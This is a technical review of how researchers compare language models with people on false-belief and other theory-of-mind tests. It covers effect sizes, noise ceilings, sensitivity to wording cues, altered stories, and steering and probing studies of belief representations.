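A likelihood-ratio test can show that a language model's log-odds do not fully account for human answers, but not how much of the human effect they leave unexplained. Significance also depends on sample size, so even a tiny shortfall becomes significant with enough data, while a large one can go undetected with too little.

Jones and colleagues compared GPT-3 with people on EPITOME, their set of six tests of reasoning about minds. On one test, GPT-3 scored 50%, the score expected from guessing, and people scored 62%. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), but a smaller one on the false-belief task was (p = 0.008), probably because that task has many more passages. Researchers therefore need to report how large the gap is, as well as whether it exists.

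### The gap in accuracy

The simplest measure is accuracy. People chose the right location 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for both GPT-3 and the best of the 41 open-weight models. Jones and colleagues tested the difference between people and GPT-3 with a regression that predicts whether an answer is right from which of the two gave it (chi-squared(1) = 6.97, p = 0.008).

Guessing gives 50%, so people score about 33 points above chance and the best models about 25, which is about three-quarters of the human margin.

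The size of the gap is quite uncertain. If we treat every answer as independent, the 8.2-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 15 points. Allowing for differences between the 12 stories would probably widen the interval.

The attention checks also raise human accuracy, and scoring only the more probable location can raise a model's accuracy, so these two features bias the comparison in opposite directions.

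Small changes in wording can shift accuracy by about as much as the gap itself. Kozachenko et al. (2025), in *On the Role of Linguistic Features in LLM Performance*, found that verbs of knowledge raised models' accuracy on tests of reasoning about minds by 4–10%, while markers of contrast lowered it by 5–9%. An eight-point gap on one set of stories could therefore be quite different on another.

### Comparing people with a range of models

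GPT-3 provided only one estimate of how large an effect text statistics can produce. With 41 models, Trott and colleagues could compare the human effect with a distribution of estimates. They measured each model's effect as the proportion of False Belief passages in which it preferred the Start location, minus the same proportion for True Belief passages. They calculated the human effect the same way, and it was considerably larger than any model's.

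This is less of an independent result than it seems, because the effect follows directly from accuracy when the two conditions are equally common:

effect = 2 × accuracy − 100%

People's 82.7% accuracy corresponds to an effect of about 65 percentage points, and the best models' 74.5% corresponds to about 49 points. The average model, at 56.4%, has an effect of only 13 points. People score highest on both measures.

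If the human effect were another draw from the same distribution as the models' effects, it would have a 2.4% chance of being the largest of the 42. But the models come from five families whose members behave alike. If each family counts as one draw, the chance rises to one in six. Adding more small models would not strengthen the result, because it depends on how high the best models score.

### An effect of wording that models can match

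Trott and colleagues got a very different result when they applied the same method to the knowledge cue, the wording of the last sentence. People chose the Start location more often after "thinks the book is in the" than after "goes to get the book from the", whatever the character had seen. In a regression on the human answers, the coefficient for changing the cue from "thinks" to "goes to get" was −1.02 (standard error 0.27, p < 0.001).

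A coefficient of −1.02 means the odds of a Start answer were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after "goes to get". If people are equally accurate in both knowledge states, roughly 57% of answers are Start after "thinks" and 43% after "goes to get", a difference of 15 points. The cue therefore affects people's answers much less than the character's knowledge, which changes the share of Start answers by 65 points.

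To get comparable coefficients for the models, Trott and colleagues converted each model's log-odds into a Start or End answer and fitted the same kind of regression. The coefficients ranged from −11.67 to 1.5, with a mean of −1.6 and a median of −1.08. The human value was at the 49th percentile, with 20 models showing a weaker or opposite effect and 21 showing a stronger one. Trott and colleagues conclude that text statistics are in principle enough to explain the average size of the cue's effect on people, but not the effect of knowledge state.

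#### Why "thinks" may suggest a false belief

The proposed explanation comes from linguistics. "Know" is a factive verb, because "Sean knows the book is in the box" presupposes that the book is there. "Think" is non-factive, because "Sean thinks the book is in the box" can be true wherever the book is. A speaker who believed that Sean was right could often have said "knows", so choosing "thinks" hints that he may be wrong. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition, and Trott and colleagues credit the idea to work by Emmanuel Chemla.

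A language model could pick up this hint from text if "thinks" often comes before claims that are uncertain or false. Trott and colleagues point out that the model would also need some way of representing how likely the claim is to be true. Still, a link between one verb and false beliefs seems easier to learn than keeping track of where everything is and what each character has seen, which the main task may require. Rivière and colleagues found that non-factive verbs sway OLMo 2 13B even when the character always knows the object's true location, which provides some support for a link to the verb itself.

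The evidence is weaker for people because the two endings differ in more than the verb. Someone who "goes to get the book" will probably come back with it, so this ending may push readers towards the End location, where the book really is. The coefficient measures only the difference between the endings, so it can't show whether "thinks" pushes people towards the Start location, "goes to get" pushes them towards the End location, or both.

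A new experiment could add the ending "looks for the book in the", which describes an action that may fail. If the explanation based on "thinks" is right, people should still choose Start more often after "thinks" than after "looks for". If the difference disappeared, the better explanation would be that people expect Sean to find the book.

#### How close the match is

The human value falls in the middle of the models' values, but those values are so spread out that this is weak evidence of a close match. The reported standard error of the mean, 0.43, implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 across the 41 models, so human effects of many sizes would have fallen well within the models' spread.

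The sizes of the most extreme coefficients also mean little. A value of −11.67 would make the odds of a Start answer over 100,000 times as high after "thinks". Regressions produce such numbers when the ending almost completely determines which location a model chooses, because an even more extreme coefficient would then fit almost equally well. The median is therefore a better summary than the mean.

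A more serious problem is that the effect grows with model size. Each tenfold increase in parameters made the coefficient about 2.0 more negative (p = 0.003). The human value is therefore in the middle partly because the sample includes many small models. A sample of larger models would probably have put the human value near the weak end.

OLMo 2 13B had a much larger gap than people do. According to the figures in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, at the end of its main training stage it preferred the Start location in 84 of the 96 passages with "thinks" but only 31 of the 96 with "goes to get". That is a difference of 55 percentage points, compared with about 15 for people. Trott and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-3 also favored Start much more strongly after "thinks", with log-odds 2.93 higher.

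These results are good evidence that a model can learn a bias of this kind from text, but much weaker evidence that text statistics would give people a bias as large as the one they have.

A more direct check would test the cue the same way as knowledge state, by asking whether it still helps predict human answers once the regression includes a model's log-odds. The regressions for the distributional baseline test already contain both predictors, so researchers could simply look at the cue's coefficient. If it stayed close to −1.02, the models' log-odds would not explain the human bias, even though the cue affects models and people by a similar amount on average. If it changed sign, the models would be overcorrecting for the cue.

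### How well models predict answers to each passage

A model can show the same average effect as people even when the effect comes from different passages. Trott and colleagues therefore also measured each model's psychometric predictive power, which is how well its outputs predict human responses to the same passages.

For their first measure, they pooled the human answers to each item and took the log of the ratio of Start to End answers. They then correlated these log-odds with each model's and squared the correlation. The result, R², is the share of the variation in the human values that a straight line can predict from the model's values. The best model, an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 13B, reached 0.26. R² rose by about 0.09 for each tenfold increase in parameters (p < 0.001).

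How low an R² of 0.26 is depends on the quality of the human data. The paper doesn't define an "item", but it plots the human values separately for True Belief and False Belief, so an item can't be a whole story. It is probably a single passage, which would have only 3.2 human answers on average.

With so few answers, participants will often all agree, which makes the ratio zero or infinite and its log unusable. Trott and colleagues must have adjusted these values or left those passages out, but they don't say which. A common adjustment is to add half an answer to each count.

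#### Estimating the noise ceiling

Because the human values are so noisy, even a perfect predictor would fall short of an R² of 1. The noise ceiling is the highest R² such a predictor could be expected to reach. Trott and colleagues don't report one, but the published accuracy allows a rough estimate.

Suppose that 82.7% of people would choose Start in every False Belief passage and 17.3% in every True Belief passage. Each passage is then 0.327 away from the overall average of 0.5. The calculation is simplest with proportions of Start answers:

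- variance between passages = 0.327² = 0.107
- variance from having only 3.2 answers = 0.827 × 0.173 ÷ 3.2 = 0.045
- noise ceiling = 0.107 ÷ (0.107 + 0.045) = 0.70

A calculation in log-odds, with three answers per passage and the half-answer adjustment, gives a similar ceiling of 0.67. The true ceiling would be lower to the extent that some passages had fewer answers than others, and higher if people find some passages harder than others.

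The ceiling on R² is about 0.7, so the best model predicts a little over a third of the variation that anything could predict. In this simplified case, a predictor based only on whether the character saw the move would reach the ceiling. Collecting 30 answers per passage would raise the ceiling to 0.96 and make R² much easier to interpret.

Like the regressions on human answers, R² does not measure the overall strength of a model's preferences. Squaring the correlation also removes its sign, so a model that consistently preferred the wrong location could score well.

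#### What log-odds add to knowledge state

The second measure asks how much a model's log-odds improve predictions of human answers when the regression already includes knowledge state. Trott and colleagues scored the improvement with the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2 × number of estimated quantities − 2 × log-likelihood

A lower AIC is better, and the first term is the penalty for added predictors. Adding the log-odds means estimating one more coefficient, so:

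change in AIC = 2 − likelihood-ratio statistic

The changes in AIC ranged from +2 (no improvement in fit) to about −8. Larger models improved the fit more, with AIC falling by a further 1.57 for each tenfold increase in parameters (p = 0.03). But OLMo 2 7B improved it most, even though OLMo 2 13B was more accurate, so a more accurate model doesn't always predict people's responses better.

These numbers are more informative when compared with the results of the distributional baseline test. Both analyses use the same larger regression, which contains knowledge state and the model's log-odds. Removing knowledge state worsened the fit by at least 123.6, measured by the likelihood-ratio statistic, whichever of the 41 models supplied the log-odds, while removing the log-odds worsened it by at most about 10.

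A regression that uses only knowledge state, a yes-or-no variable for whether the character saw the move, therefore predicts human answers far better than one that uses only a model's log-odds for the 192 passages. The difference is at least 113 points on that scale for every model. This comparison measures the gap better than the 8.2-point difference in accuracy does, because it uses people's actual answers to each passage and lets the regression adjust the strength of the model's preferences.

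### The gap on other tasks

Other tasks help show whether the gap on the false-belief task is unusual. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, ran a similar comparison on affordances, the actions that an object makes possible. For example, someone with wet feet and no towel could dry them with a shirt but not with a pair of glasses.

The 18 scenarios came from a 2000 study by Glenberg and Robertson, who chose the objects so that the sensible and senseless uses would be equally unrelated to the rest of the scenario by the measure of an early statistical model of word meaning. In the new study, 123 students rated how sensible each use was from 1 to 7. GPT-3's surprisal was higher for senseless uses, so the model was sensitive to affordances, unlike the older language models BERT and RoBERTa.

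GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variance in the ratings, while whether a use was possible explained 34%. Jones and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-3 accounts for about a third of the human effect. The ratio of the two figures is 0.38, but it probably overstates GPT-3's share, because some of the 13% may have nothing to do with affordances. For instance, surprisal also reflects how common a word is, although the researchers controlled for word frequency in their main tests.

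Adding the affordance condition to a regression that already included GPT-3's surprisal still improved the fit considerably (a statistic of 36.8, compared with 45.7 without the surprisal). A similar gap therefore appears outside reasoning about minds, where experience with physical objects might help people.

#### Six tests of reasoning about minds

Jones and colleagues chose the six EPITOME tests to cover different abilities. Besides the false-belief task, they included a test of recursive mindreading (beliefs about beliefs) and questions about the emotions of characters in a short story by Ernest Hemingway. Another test was about why characters say things they don't literally mean, such as white lies.

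The last two concerned what a speaker knows. "It's cold in here" may be a request to turn on the heater, but that reading is less plausible if the speaker knows the heater is broken. "Some of the pizzas have cheese in the crust" suggests that not all of them do, but only if the speaker has checked every pizza. Linguists call this second inference a scalar implicature.

The table gives the results for GPT-3. For scalar implicature, it includes only the second of two experiments because the wording of the first may have been ambiguous. The final column shows whether the characters' or speakers' knowledge or beliefs still affected human answers after controlling for GPT-3's predictions.

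| Test | GPT-3 | People | p for the difference | Human effect remaining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 74% | 83% | 0.008 | Yes |
| Recursive mindreading | 73% | 85% | 0.003 | Yes |
| Emotions in a short story | 62% | 46% | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Non-literal remarks | 83% | 86% | 0.73 | Not tested |
| Indirect requests | 50% | 62% | 0.41 | Yes |
| Scalar implicature | 45% | 72% | < 0.001 | Yes |

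A human effect remained on all four tests where the researchers looked for one, but the false-belief and recursive mindreading results are more informative than the other two because GPT-3 responded to what characters knew or believed on those tests. On the request test, GPT-3 interpreted every possible request as a request, and its preferences did not reliably depend on whether the speaker knew about the obstacle, so its log-odds had little chance of explaining why that knowledge mattered to people. On the scalar implicature test, GPT-3 failed to draw the implicature when the speaker had checked every pizza.

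The short-story result shows that people don't always outscore language models. GPT-3 scored higher on the questions about emotions, though not significantly, and part of its advantage may come from better reading comprehension. It answered every comprehension question correctly, and participants who also got them all right averaged 57% on the emotion questions, much closer to GPT-3's 62%.

#### Beliefs about beliefs

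Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, tested how many levels of nested mental states people and GPT-3 could follow. "Anne knows that Bob believes Charlie is leaving" has two levels. They used four stories with up to seven levels. After each story, participants chose which of two continuations was consistent with it. For GPT-3, the researchers compared the probabilities of the continuations after correcting for how likely each one was without the story.

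People performed above chance at every level up to the seventh, the highest tested. GPT-3 matched them up to the fourth level, averaging 86% to their 87%, but dropped sharply at the fifth. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-3 stayed above 80% up to the seventh level on control questions with equally long chains of other relations, such as who is whose sister.

Even where the averages match, GPT-3 may not answer the way people do. Across the questions about mental states, human accuracy correlated only weakly with GPT-3's preference for the right answer (r = 0.14, R² = 0.02, p = 0.036). In the EPITOME analysis, with 66 participants, the relationship was not significant (p = 0.075). Jones and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-3 probably use different information.

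This R² is not directly comparable with the 0.26 from the false-belief task. In the false-belief analysis, a model can explain variance by preferring Start in False Belief passages and End in True Belief ones, as people do. The recursive mindreading analysis measures preference for the right answer, so a model can explain variance only if that preference is weaker on the questions people find harder. The closer equivalent from the false-belief task is the change in AIC, which is also small. In addition, human accuracy is high at most levels of the recursive mindreading task, which leaves little variation for any model to predict.

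### Comparing language models with a model of beliefs

The comparisons so far show that language models leave much of the human effect unexplained, but they don't show what would explain the rest. One candidate is a theory that represents beliefs explicitly. Pan and Bergen (2025) compared such a theory with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*

Pan and Bergen studied what people infer about a speaker's beliefs from a question. For example, when Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", listeners tend to infer that Paul believes Julian does. They infer it less strongly if he asks whether John "thinks" so, or if they have learned that Julian is German rather than Cuban. People had rated how certain the speaker was in an earlier experiment, and Pan and Bergen asked the language models for the same ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

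The rival theory uses the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. It has three steps:

1. An imagined literal listener takes each question at face value. A question fits any strength of belief above a threshold that depends on the verb.
2. A speaker chooses between five possible questions, including versions with "know", "think" and neither verb. The speaker favours questions that would lead the literal listener to the right belief, with a penalty for longer ones.
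3. The real listener works backwards from the chosen question to the speaker's belief and combines the result with what seemed likely beforehand.

In the second step, the probability of a question is proportional to:

exp(α × (ln P(belief | question) − cost))

P is the probability that the literal listener assigns to the speaker's belief after hearing the question, and α controls how strongly the speaker favours the best option.

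For "know" and "think", the Bayesian model predicted human ratings better than any of the language models. Its AIC was 221.6, compared with 309.3 for GPT-4, 342.0 for GPT-4o and 380.4 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding its predictions to a regression with a language model's ratings always improved the fit (statistics from 89.9 to 159.8), but adding a language model's ratings to one with the Bayesian predictions never improved it significantly (statistics of 1.46 or less).

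Pan and Bergen take this as a sign that human-like inferences of this kind might need explicit representations of beliefs. However, their comparison gives the Bayesian model an important advantage. They set its α and two cost terms to values fitted to earlier human ratings of the same two verbs, but made no such adjustment to the language models. Estimating those values from other verbs would make the test fairer.

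The Bayesian model's advantage is also in the pattern of its ratings rather than their level. For "think", its ratings were on average 0.22 too high, while the language models' were 0.16 to 0.25 too low. For "know", GPT-4's average nearly matched the human average, while the Bayesian model's was 0.14 too high. The regressions behind the AIC values correct for errors like these by adjusting the baseline and scale of each set of predictions.

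The results also don't set a limit on what text statistics can explain. All three language models had been instruction-tuned and trained on human feedback, and Pan and Bergen used ratings that the models wrote when prompted because the full probabilities were not available. They acknowledge that such ratings don't always match a model's underlying probabilities.

A similar comparison on the false-belief task would need a belief model that makes graded predictions for each passage. Knowledge state is a crude belief model that predicts Start whenever the character missed the move and End otherwise. A better model could include the chance that a reader forgets a location or overlooks the character's absence, with its parameters estimated from some stories and tested on others. If it also predicted which passages people get wrong, and language models' log-odds did not improve its predictions,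 that would be stronger evidence for explicit beliefs than the residual effect of knowledge state alone.

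## Checking whether a model follows the belief or the wording

A language model can choose the right location because it has kept track of what the character saw, or because some phrase in the passage usually appears with that location. The average score over all 192 passages can be the same in both cases. Researchers distinguish the two cases by splitting the scores by wording, asking about other parts of the story, altering the story so that the usual answer is wrong, and examining the model's internal activity.

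### How an average hides a shortcut

OLMo 2 13B averaged 64.1% at the end of its main training stage, but its accuracy varied widely with the passage's ending. In the figures from *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, when passages ended in "thinks", the model was right in 93.8% of False Belief passages but only 18.8% of True Belief ones, such as when David watches the wine being moved. When they ended in "goes to get", it was right in 54.2% of False Belief passages and 89.6% of True Belief ones. A test that used only False Belief passages ending in "thinks" would therefore rank this model above the human average of 82.7%.

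The table shows how often each of the four OLMo 2 models chose the Start location, calculated from the models' accuracies. "Missed" means the character didn't see the move, and "saw" means he did.

| Model | "Thinks": missed | "Thinks": saw | Difference | "Goes to get": missed | "Goes to get": saw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 25% | 4 | 25% | 23% | 2 |
| 7B | 56% | 31% | 25 | 4% | 0% | 4 |
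| 13B | 94% | 81% | 13 | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 32B | 98% | 65% | 33 | 83% | 25% | 58 |

After "thinks", the 13B model chose Start almost as often when the character saw the move as when he missed it. Its high score in the False Belief passages with "thinks" therefore comes mostly from a general tendency to choose Start.

The model is still sensitive to what characters know. After "goes to get", the character's knowledge changes the model's choices by 44 percentage points. Even after "thinks", its log-odds may shift substantially without changing sign, because they favor Start so strongly to begin with. GPT-3's log-odds also shifted less after "thinks", though still reliably.

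The "goes to get" ending is more informative for the two larger models. On passages with that ending, the 13B model is right 72% of the time and the 32B model 79%, compared with 56% and 67% on passages ending in "thinks". The 32B model's 79% is close to the human average, though that average covers both endings.

Rivière and colleagues regard False Belief passages with the implicit cue as the most diagnostic of the four kinds. A model can't get them right by naming the object's real location, or by choosing Start only after "thinks". It could still get them right by always choosing Start, so the score means little without the matching True Belief score.

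Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same crossover across all 17 models, using a Bayesian regression, which gives a range of probable values for each effect. Replacing "thinks" with "goes to get" cut the odds of a right answer to about a third in False Belief passages and multiplied them by about 2.6 in True Belief passages. The interaction between knowledge state and cue was 2.07 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from 1.70 to 2.46. That interval is probably too narrow, because the regression ignores differences between the 12 stories, but it would still exclude zero if it were considerably wider. Both the accuracies and the regression show that explicit endings, the ones with "thinks", help performance in False Belief passages, although one sentence in the paper says they hurt it.

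The researchers suggest that two learned associations influence the models. One links "thinks" with people who are mistaken, a bias that human readers may share. The other links the general plot, in which someone leaves and an object moves, with a false belief. They don't conclude that the models can't track beliefs at all, since these associations could also help or hinder a model that can.

### What later training does to the crossover

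Instruction tuning weakens the crossover. In the regression, it multiplied the odds of a right answer in False Belief passages by about 1.4 after "thinks" and by about 2.0 after "goes to get", where models were less accurate.

Reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, had the opposite effect. Compared with base models, it roughly doubled the odds of a right answer in False Belief passages ending in "thinks", but lowered them by about 30% in those ending in "goes to get". True Belief performance also suffered relative to the gain after "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that reasoning training specialises models for explicit False Belief questions at the expense of the rest.

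The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The reasoning models came from only two families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, and the intervals are wide. The effect on implicit False Belief passages, for example, could be anywhere from −1.93 to −0.24 in log-odds. The researchers also scored the probability of a location directly after the unfinished sentence, so the models had no chance to write out any reasoning. The result describes how this training changes a model's immediate preferences, which may differ from its answers in normal use.

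The developer of the OLMo 2 models released a copy of each after every stage of training, so researchers can compare the stages. The smaller models improved on False Belief passages with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, and with direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two replies. True Belief accuracy mostly held steady but fell markedly in the 32B model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that this model had learned the standard plot so well that it gave the standard answer even where it was wrong. In the 13B model, the bias after "thinks" persisted through every later stage, as Rivière and colleagues also found.

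### Steering a model with the difference between two endings

The crossover is a correlation between endings and answers. To test what causes it, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed a model's internal activity without changing the text. Each layer of a language model represents every token in a passage as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can add to or subtract from these numbers to see how the answer changes, which is called steering.

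They used the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, whose accuracy differs sharply between the two endings, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took pairs of passages that were identical up to the last sentence, with one ending in "thinks the wine is in the" and the other in "goes to get the wine from the".
2. They recorded the activations at the final token of each passage in layers 8 to 16, and subtracted those for the implicit ending from those for the explicit one. They called the result a "think vector".
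3. They calculated the vector from 11 stories and tested it on the twelfth, so that it could not carry information about the tested story, such as its location words.
4. They ran the model on the tested passages with the vector added to its activations or subtracted from them, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy of the unsteered model.

Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12, with these effects on accuracy:

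| Passages | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| False Belief, "goes to get" | Rises | Falls |
| False Belief, "thinks" | Falls | Falls |
| True Belief, "goes to get" | Falls | Rises |
| True Belief, "thinks" | Little change | Rises |

If the vector pushes the model towards Start, adding it should raise accuracy in False Belief passages and lower it in True Belief ones, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Six of the eight results fit this prediction. The clear exception is that adding the vector lowered accuracy in False Belief passages that already ended in "thinks". The unsteered model's accuracy was already near its maximum there, so adding the vector could help little and may have disrupted the model.

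This is better evidence about cause than the crossover alone, because the passage stays the same and only the activations change. A random disturbance might lower accuracy but would be unlikely to raise it in only the three places where a push towards or away from Start should help.

The paper's abstract goes further and calls the think vector the causal driver of the models' behaviour on the task, but the experiment doesn't establish that the verb is responsible. The two endings also differ in "is in" and "from", and one describes a state of mind while the other describes an errand, so the vector includes these differences too. A vector built from "thinks the wine is in the" and "knows the wine is in the" would isolate the verb much better because the grammar would be the same.

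The experiment also doesn't show that the model ignores what characters know, because adding the vector could change the model's answer even if the model normally uses that information. The researchers suggest asking factual questions while the vector is in place. If the vector also made the model more likely to say that the wine really ended up in the garage, it would be shifting the location in general rather than the character's belief about it.

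### Asking about the character who moved the object

In David's story, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge, so she knows where it is whether or not David saw her do it. Rivière and colleagues changed only the name in the last sentence of each of the 192 passages, so that David's story, for example, ends with "Marta thinks the wine is in the". The right answer is now always the End location. A model that distinguishes between the two characters should choose it every time, regardless of what David knows.

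At the end of its main training stage, OLMo 2 13B failed in two ways. It favoured the garage when the sentence said that Marta "thinks", and it gave the garage a higher probability when David had missed the move. By the regression's estimates, "thinks" made the odds of the garage over the fridge about nine times as high, and David's ignorance made them about 2.5 times as high. (The paper labels the regression's reference conditions in a way that would reverse both effects, but its text and charts agree on the direction.)

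The effect of David's ignorance is the more telling of the two. People might also hesitate over "Marta thinks the wine is in the", because a writer who uses "thinks" about someone who has just moved the wine may be hinting that something has happened since. Nobody has yet collected human answers to these passages, so it isn't clear how much of the effect of "thinks" is a mistake. But no such hint explains why a model should treat Marta as having lost track of the wine because David was out of the house.

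The model may have learned that a story in which someone doesn't see an object being moved ends with a search in the old place, without linking the search to the person who missed the move. In the original passages, the last sentence is always about David, so this shortcut gives the same answer as tracking his belief.

On factual questions about the same stories, OLMo 2 13B was more accurate about where the object was than about who first put it there. It tended to name Marta both as the person who moved the wine and as the person who stored it. Its correct answers about who moved the wine are therefore weak evidence that it tracked who moved the wine, since a model that always names Marta would score 100% on that question and 0% on the question about who stored it. A simple preference for the most recent name doesn't explain the error, because David is the last person named before the question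 in the printed passages.

How much this error matters for the false-belief task is debatable. Rivière and colleagues argue that a model should need to know which character moved the object to each place. But to predict where David will look, it may be enough to know where the wine was when he left, since he would look in the garage even if a neighbour had stored it there. The error shows that the model represents the scene incompletely, while its mistakes about Marta's belief bear directly on whether it tracks beliefs at all.

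### Stories altered so that the usual answer is wrong

The idea of asking about the second character goes back to *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023). Ullman started with two of Michal Kosinski's stories that GPT-3.5 had answered questions about correctly. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. Ullman changed each story in four ways, so that either the character should no longer hold the false belief or the question was about someone who never held it.

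The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer, which is "chocolate" in the bag stories and the cat's original place in the others. The middle column is for endings that mention a belief, such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and the last column is for endings that don't, such as "She loves eating" or "John will look for the cat in the".

| Change to the story | Ending with "believes" or "thinks" | Other ending |
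|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The containers for the cat are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, in plain view | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

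GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. In all eight stories, the wrong answer was more probable when the sentence mentioned a belief. This agrees with later studies of the 192 passages, although Ullman did not set out to compare the endings and each row comes from a single story.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine answered a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly but failed completely on 213 × 261, nobody would say that it can multiply with 99% accuracy. The failure would suggest that it had memorised answers instead of learning a general method.

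The argument is sound if the altered story differs from the original only in what the character believes. Some of Ullman's alterations don't clearly meet this condition. In the story about the phone call, Mark tells John he is going to move the cat, but the text still says that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". In the story that asks about Mark, the same words apply to both men. A reader could take that sentence literally and give the answer Ullman counts as wrong. The printed examples of the passages Rivière and colleagues used for Marta avoid this problem because nothing in them says that she has forgotten anything.

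The model was also sensitive to details that have nothing to do with beliefs. In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman reported that GPT-3.5 predicted that Sam loves eating chocolate even when the bag was transparent. He later traced this to an accidental double space in the prompt. With a single space, popcorn was the more probable answer.

#### Why models failed on the transparent container

Natalie Shapira and colleagues turned Ullman's examples into a systematic test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen report in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time when the container was transparent. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the models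 were following the misleading label.

To find out which step of the reasoning had failed, Pi and colleagues took 14 of these stories and added one missing inference at a time. They collected 20 answers from each model for every story. If spelling out an inference raised the score, the model had probably failed to make that inference on its own.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
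| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | Not tested | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

Telling the models that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, as the second row of the table shows. This counts against the explanation in *Understanding Large Language Models* that they knew too little about transparency. GPT-4 seems to have missed that a person who looks at a transparent container will recognise the contents.

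The last two rows test other explanations for the jump to 90%. Adding a sentence of the same length about the label helped only a little, so the extra distance between the label and the answer isn't the main reason. Mentioning what goes on in the character's mind helped more, but GPT-4 still fell far short of 90%.

The result shows that GPT-4 was doing more than matching these stories to a familiar plot. If it had only learned that a misleading label leads to a false belief, one added clause should not have changed its answers in 13 of the 14 stories. But the clause also removes most of the difficulty, because "recognizes what is inside" nearly states what the character believes. The hard part of tracking beliefs is working them out from what a person could see.

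#### What newer models do

Altered stories lose their value as tests once they enter developers' training data, a risk Ullman acknowledged. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles. They gave these stories and standard psychological tests to models that reason in writing before they answer, such as GPT-5, and marked both the reasoning and the answers. Claude was the only model in the study that could run both with and without this reasoning step, so it offered the most direct comparison.

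The reasoning models were consistently more robust to changes in the stories and prompts. De Haan and colleagues interpret this as greater reliability in finding the right answer rather than a new kind of reasoning about minds. They draw on earlier evidence that reasoning training mostly helps a model reach solutions its base model could already produce some of the time. They also caution that they could not fully control the comparison because of the developers' systems.

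A separate experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It asked models how likely a character was to look in each of several coloured containers. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container that matched her belief at all three levels of reasoning effort tested. GPT-4o-mini gave that container only 12–35% and spread the rest over the others, as if it had been asked where the object could be. GPT-4o sometimes put all the probability on the correct container and sometimes put it all on the container that now stood in the correct one's old position. GPT-4o's error concerns whether the character keeps track of a container or a position, but a score of zero would not distinguish it from a failure to consider her belief.

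These results make it less plausible that the newer models always rely on the standard plot. They don't apply to the crossover described above, because the models in these tests could reason before answering, while the 192 passages require an immediate completion.

### Evidence for beliefs inside the model

If a model tracks beliefs, its activations should contain information about what each character believes, and changing that information should change its answers.

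Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for such information in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either in front of Noor or without her noticing. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They then trained a probe, a simple regression that tries to read from the model's activations whether the statement is true:

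probability that the statement is true = σ(w · x + b)

The vector x contains the activations of one attention head, a component that moves information between words. The weights w and the baseline b are fitted to the data, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. One set of probes was trained to predict whether the statement was true in the story, and another set to predict whether Noor believed it.

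Many attention heads showed whether the statement was actually true. Most were no better than chance for Noor's view, but a group in the middle layers reached more than 80%. No single phrase could produce that result, because each story appears with both statements, so "does not see" occurs equally often with statements Noor believes and statements she doesn't. The activations must combine what she saw with what the statement says. But they could do this with a narrow rule that works only for stories with a sentence of the form "Noor does not see".

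A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. Zhu and colleagues therefore steered the activations in the direction their probes associated with "true for the character, false in reality". The table shows two models' accuracy on questions about what the character believes. The last column shows the share of stories a model got right in both versions.

| Model | Steering | True Belief | False Belief | Both |
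|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | Belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Mistral's results are good evidence that the direction matters. Steering nearly doubled the share of stories it got right in both versions, while a random direction had almost no effect. For DeepSeek, steering raised the False Belief score by 27 points, but the share right in both versions rose by only one point. The False Belief score alone therefore overstates how much steering helped DeepSeek tell the two kinds of story apart.

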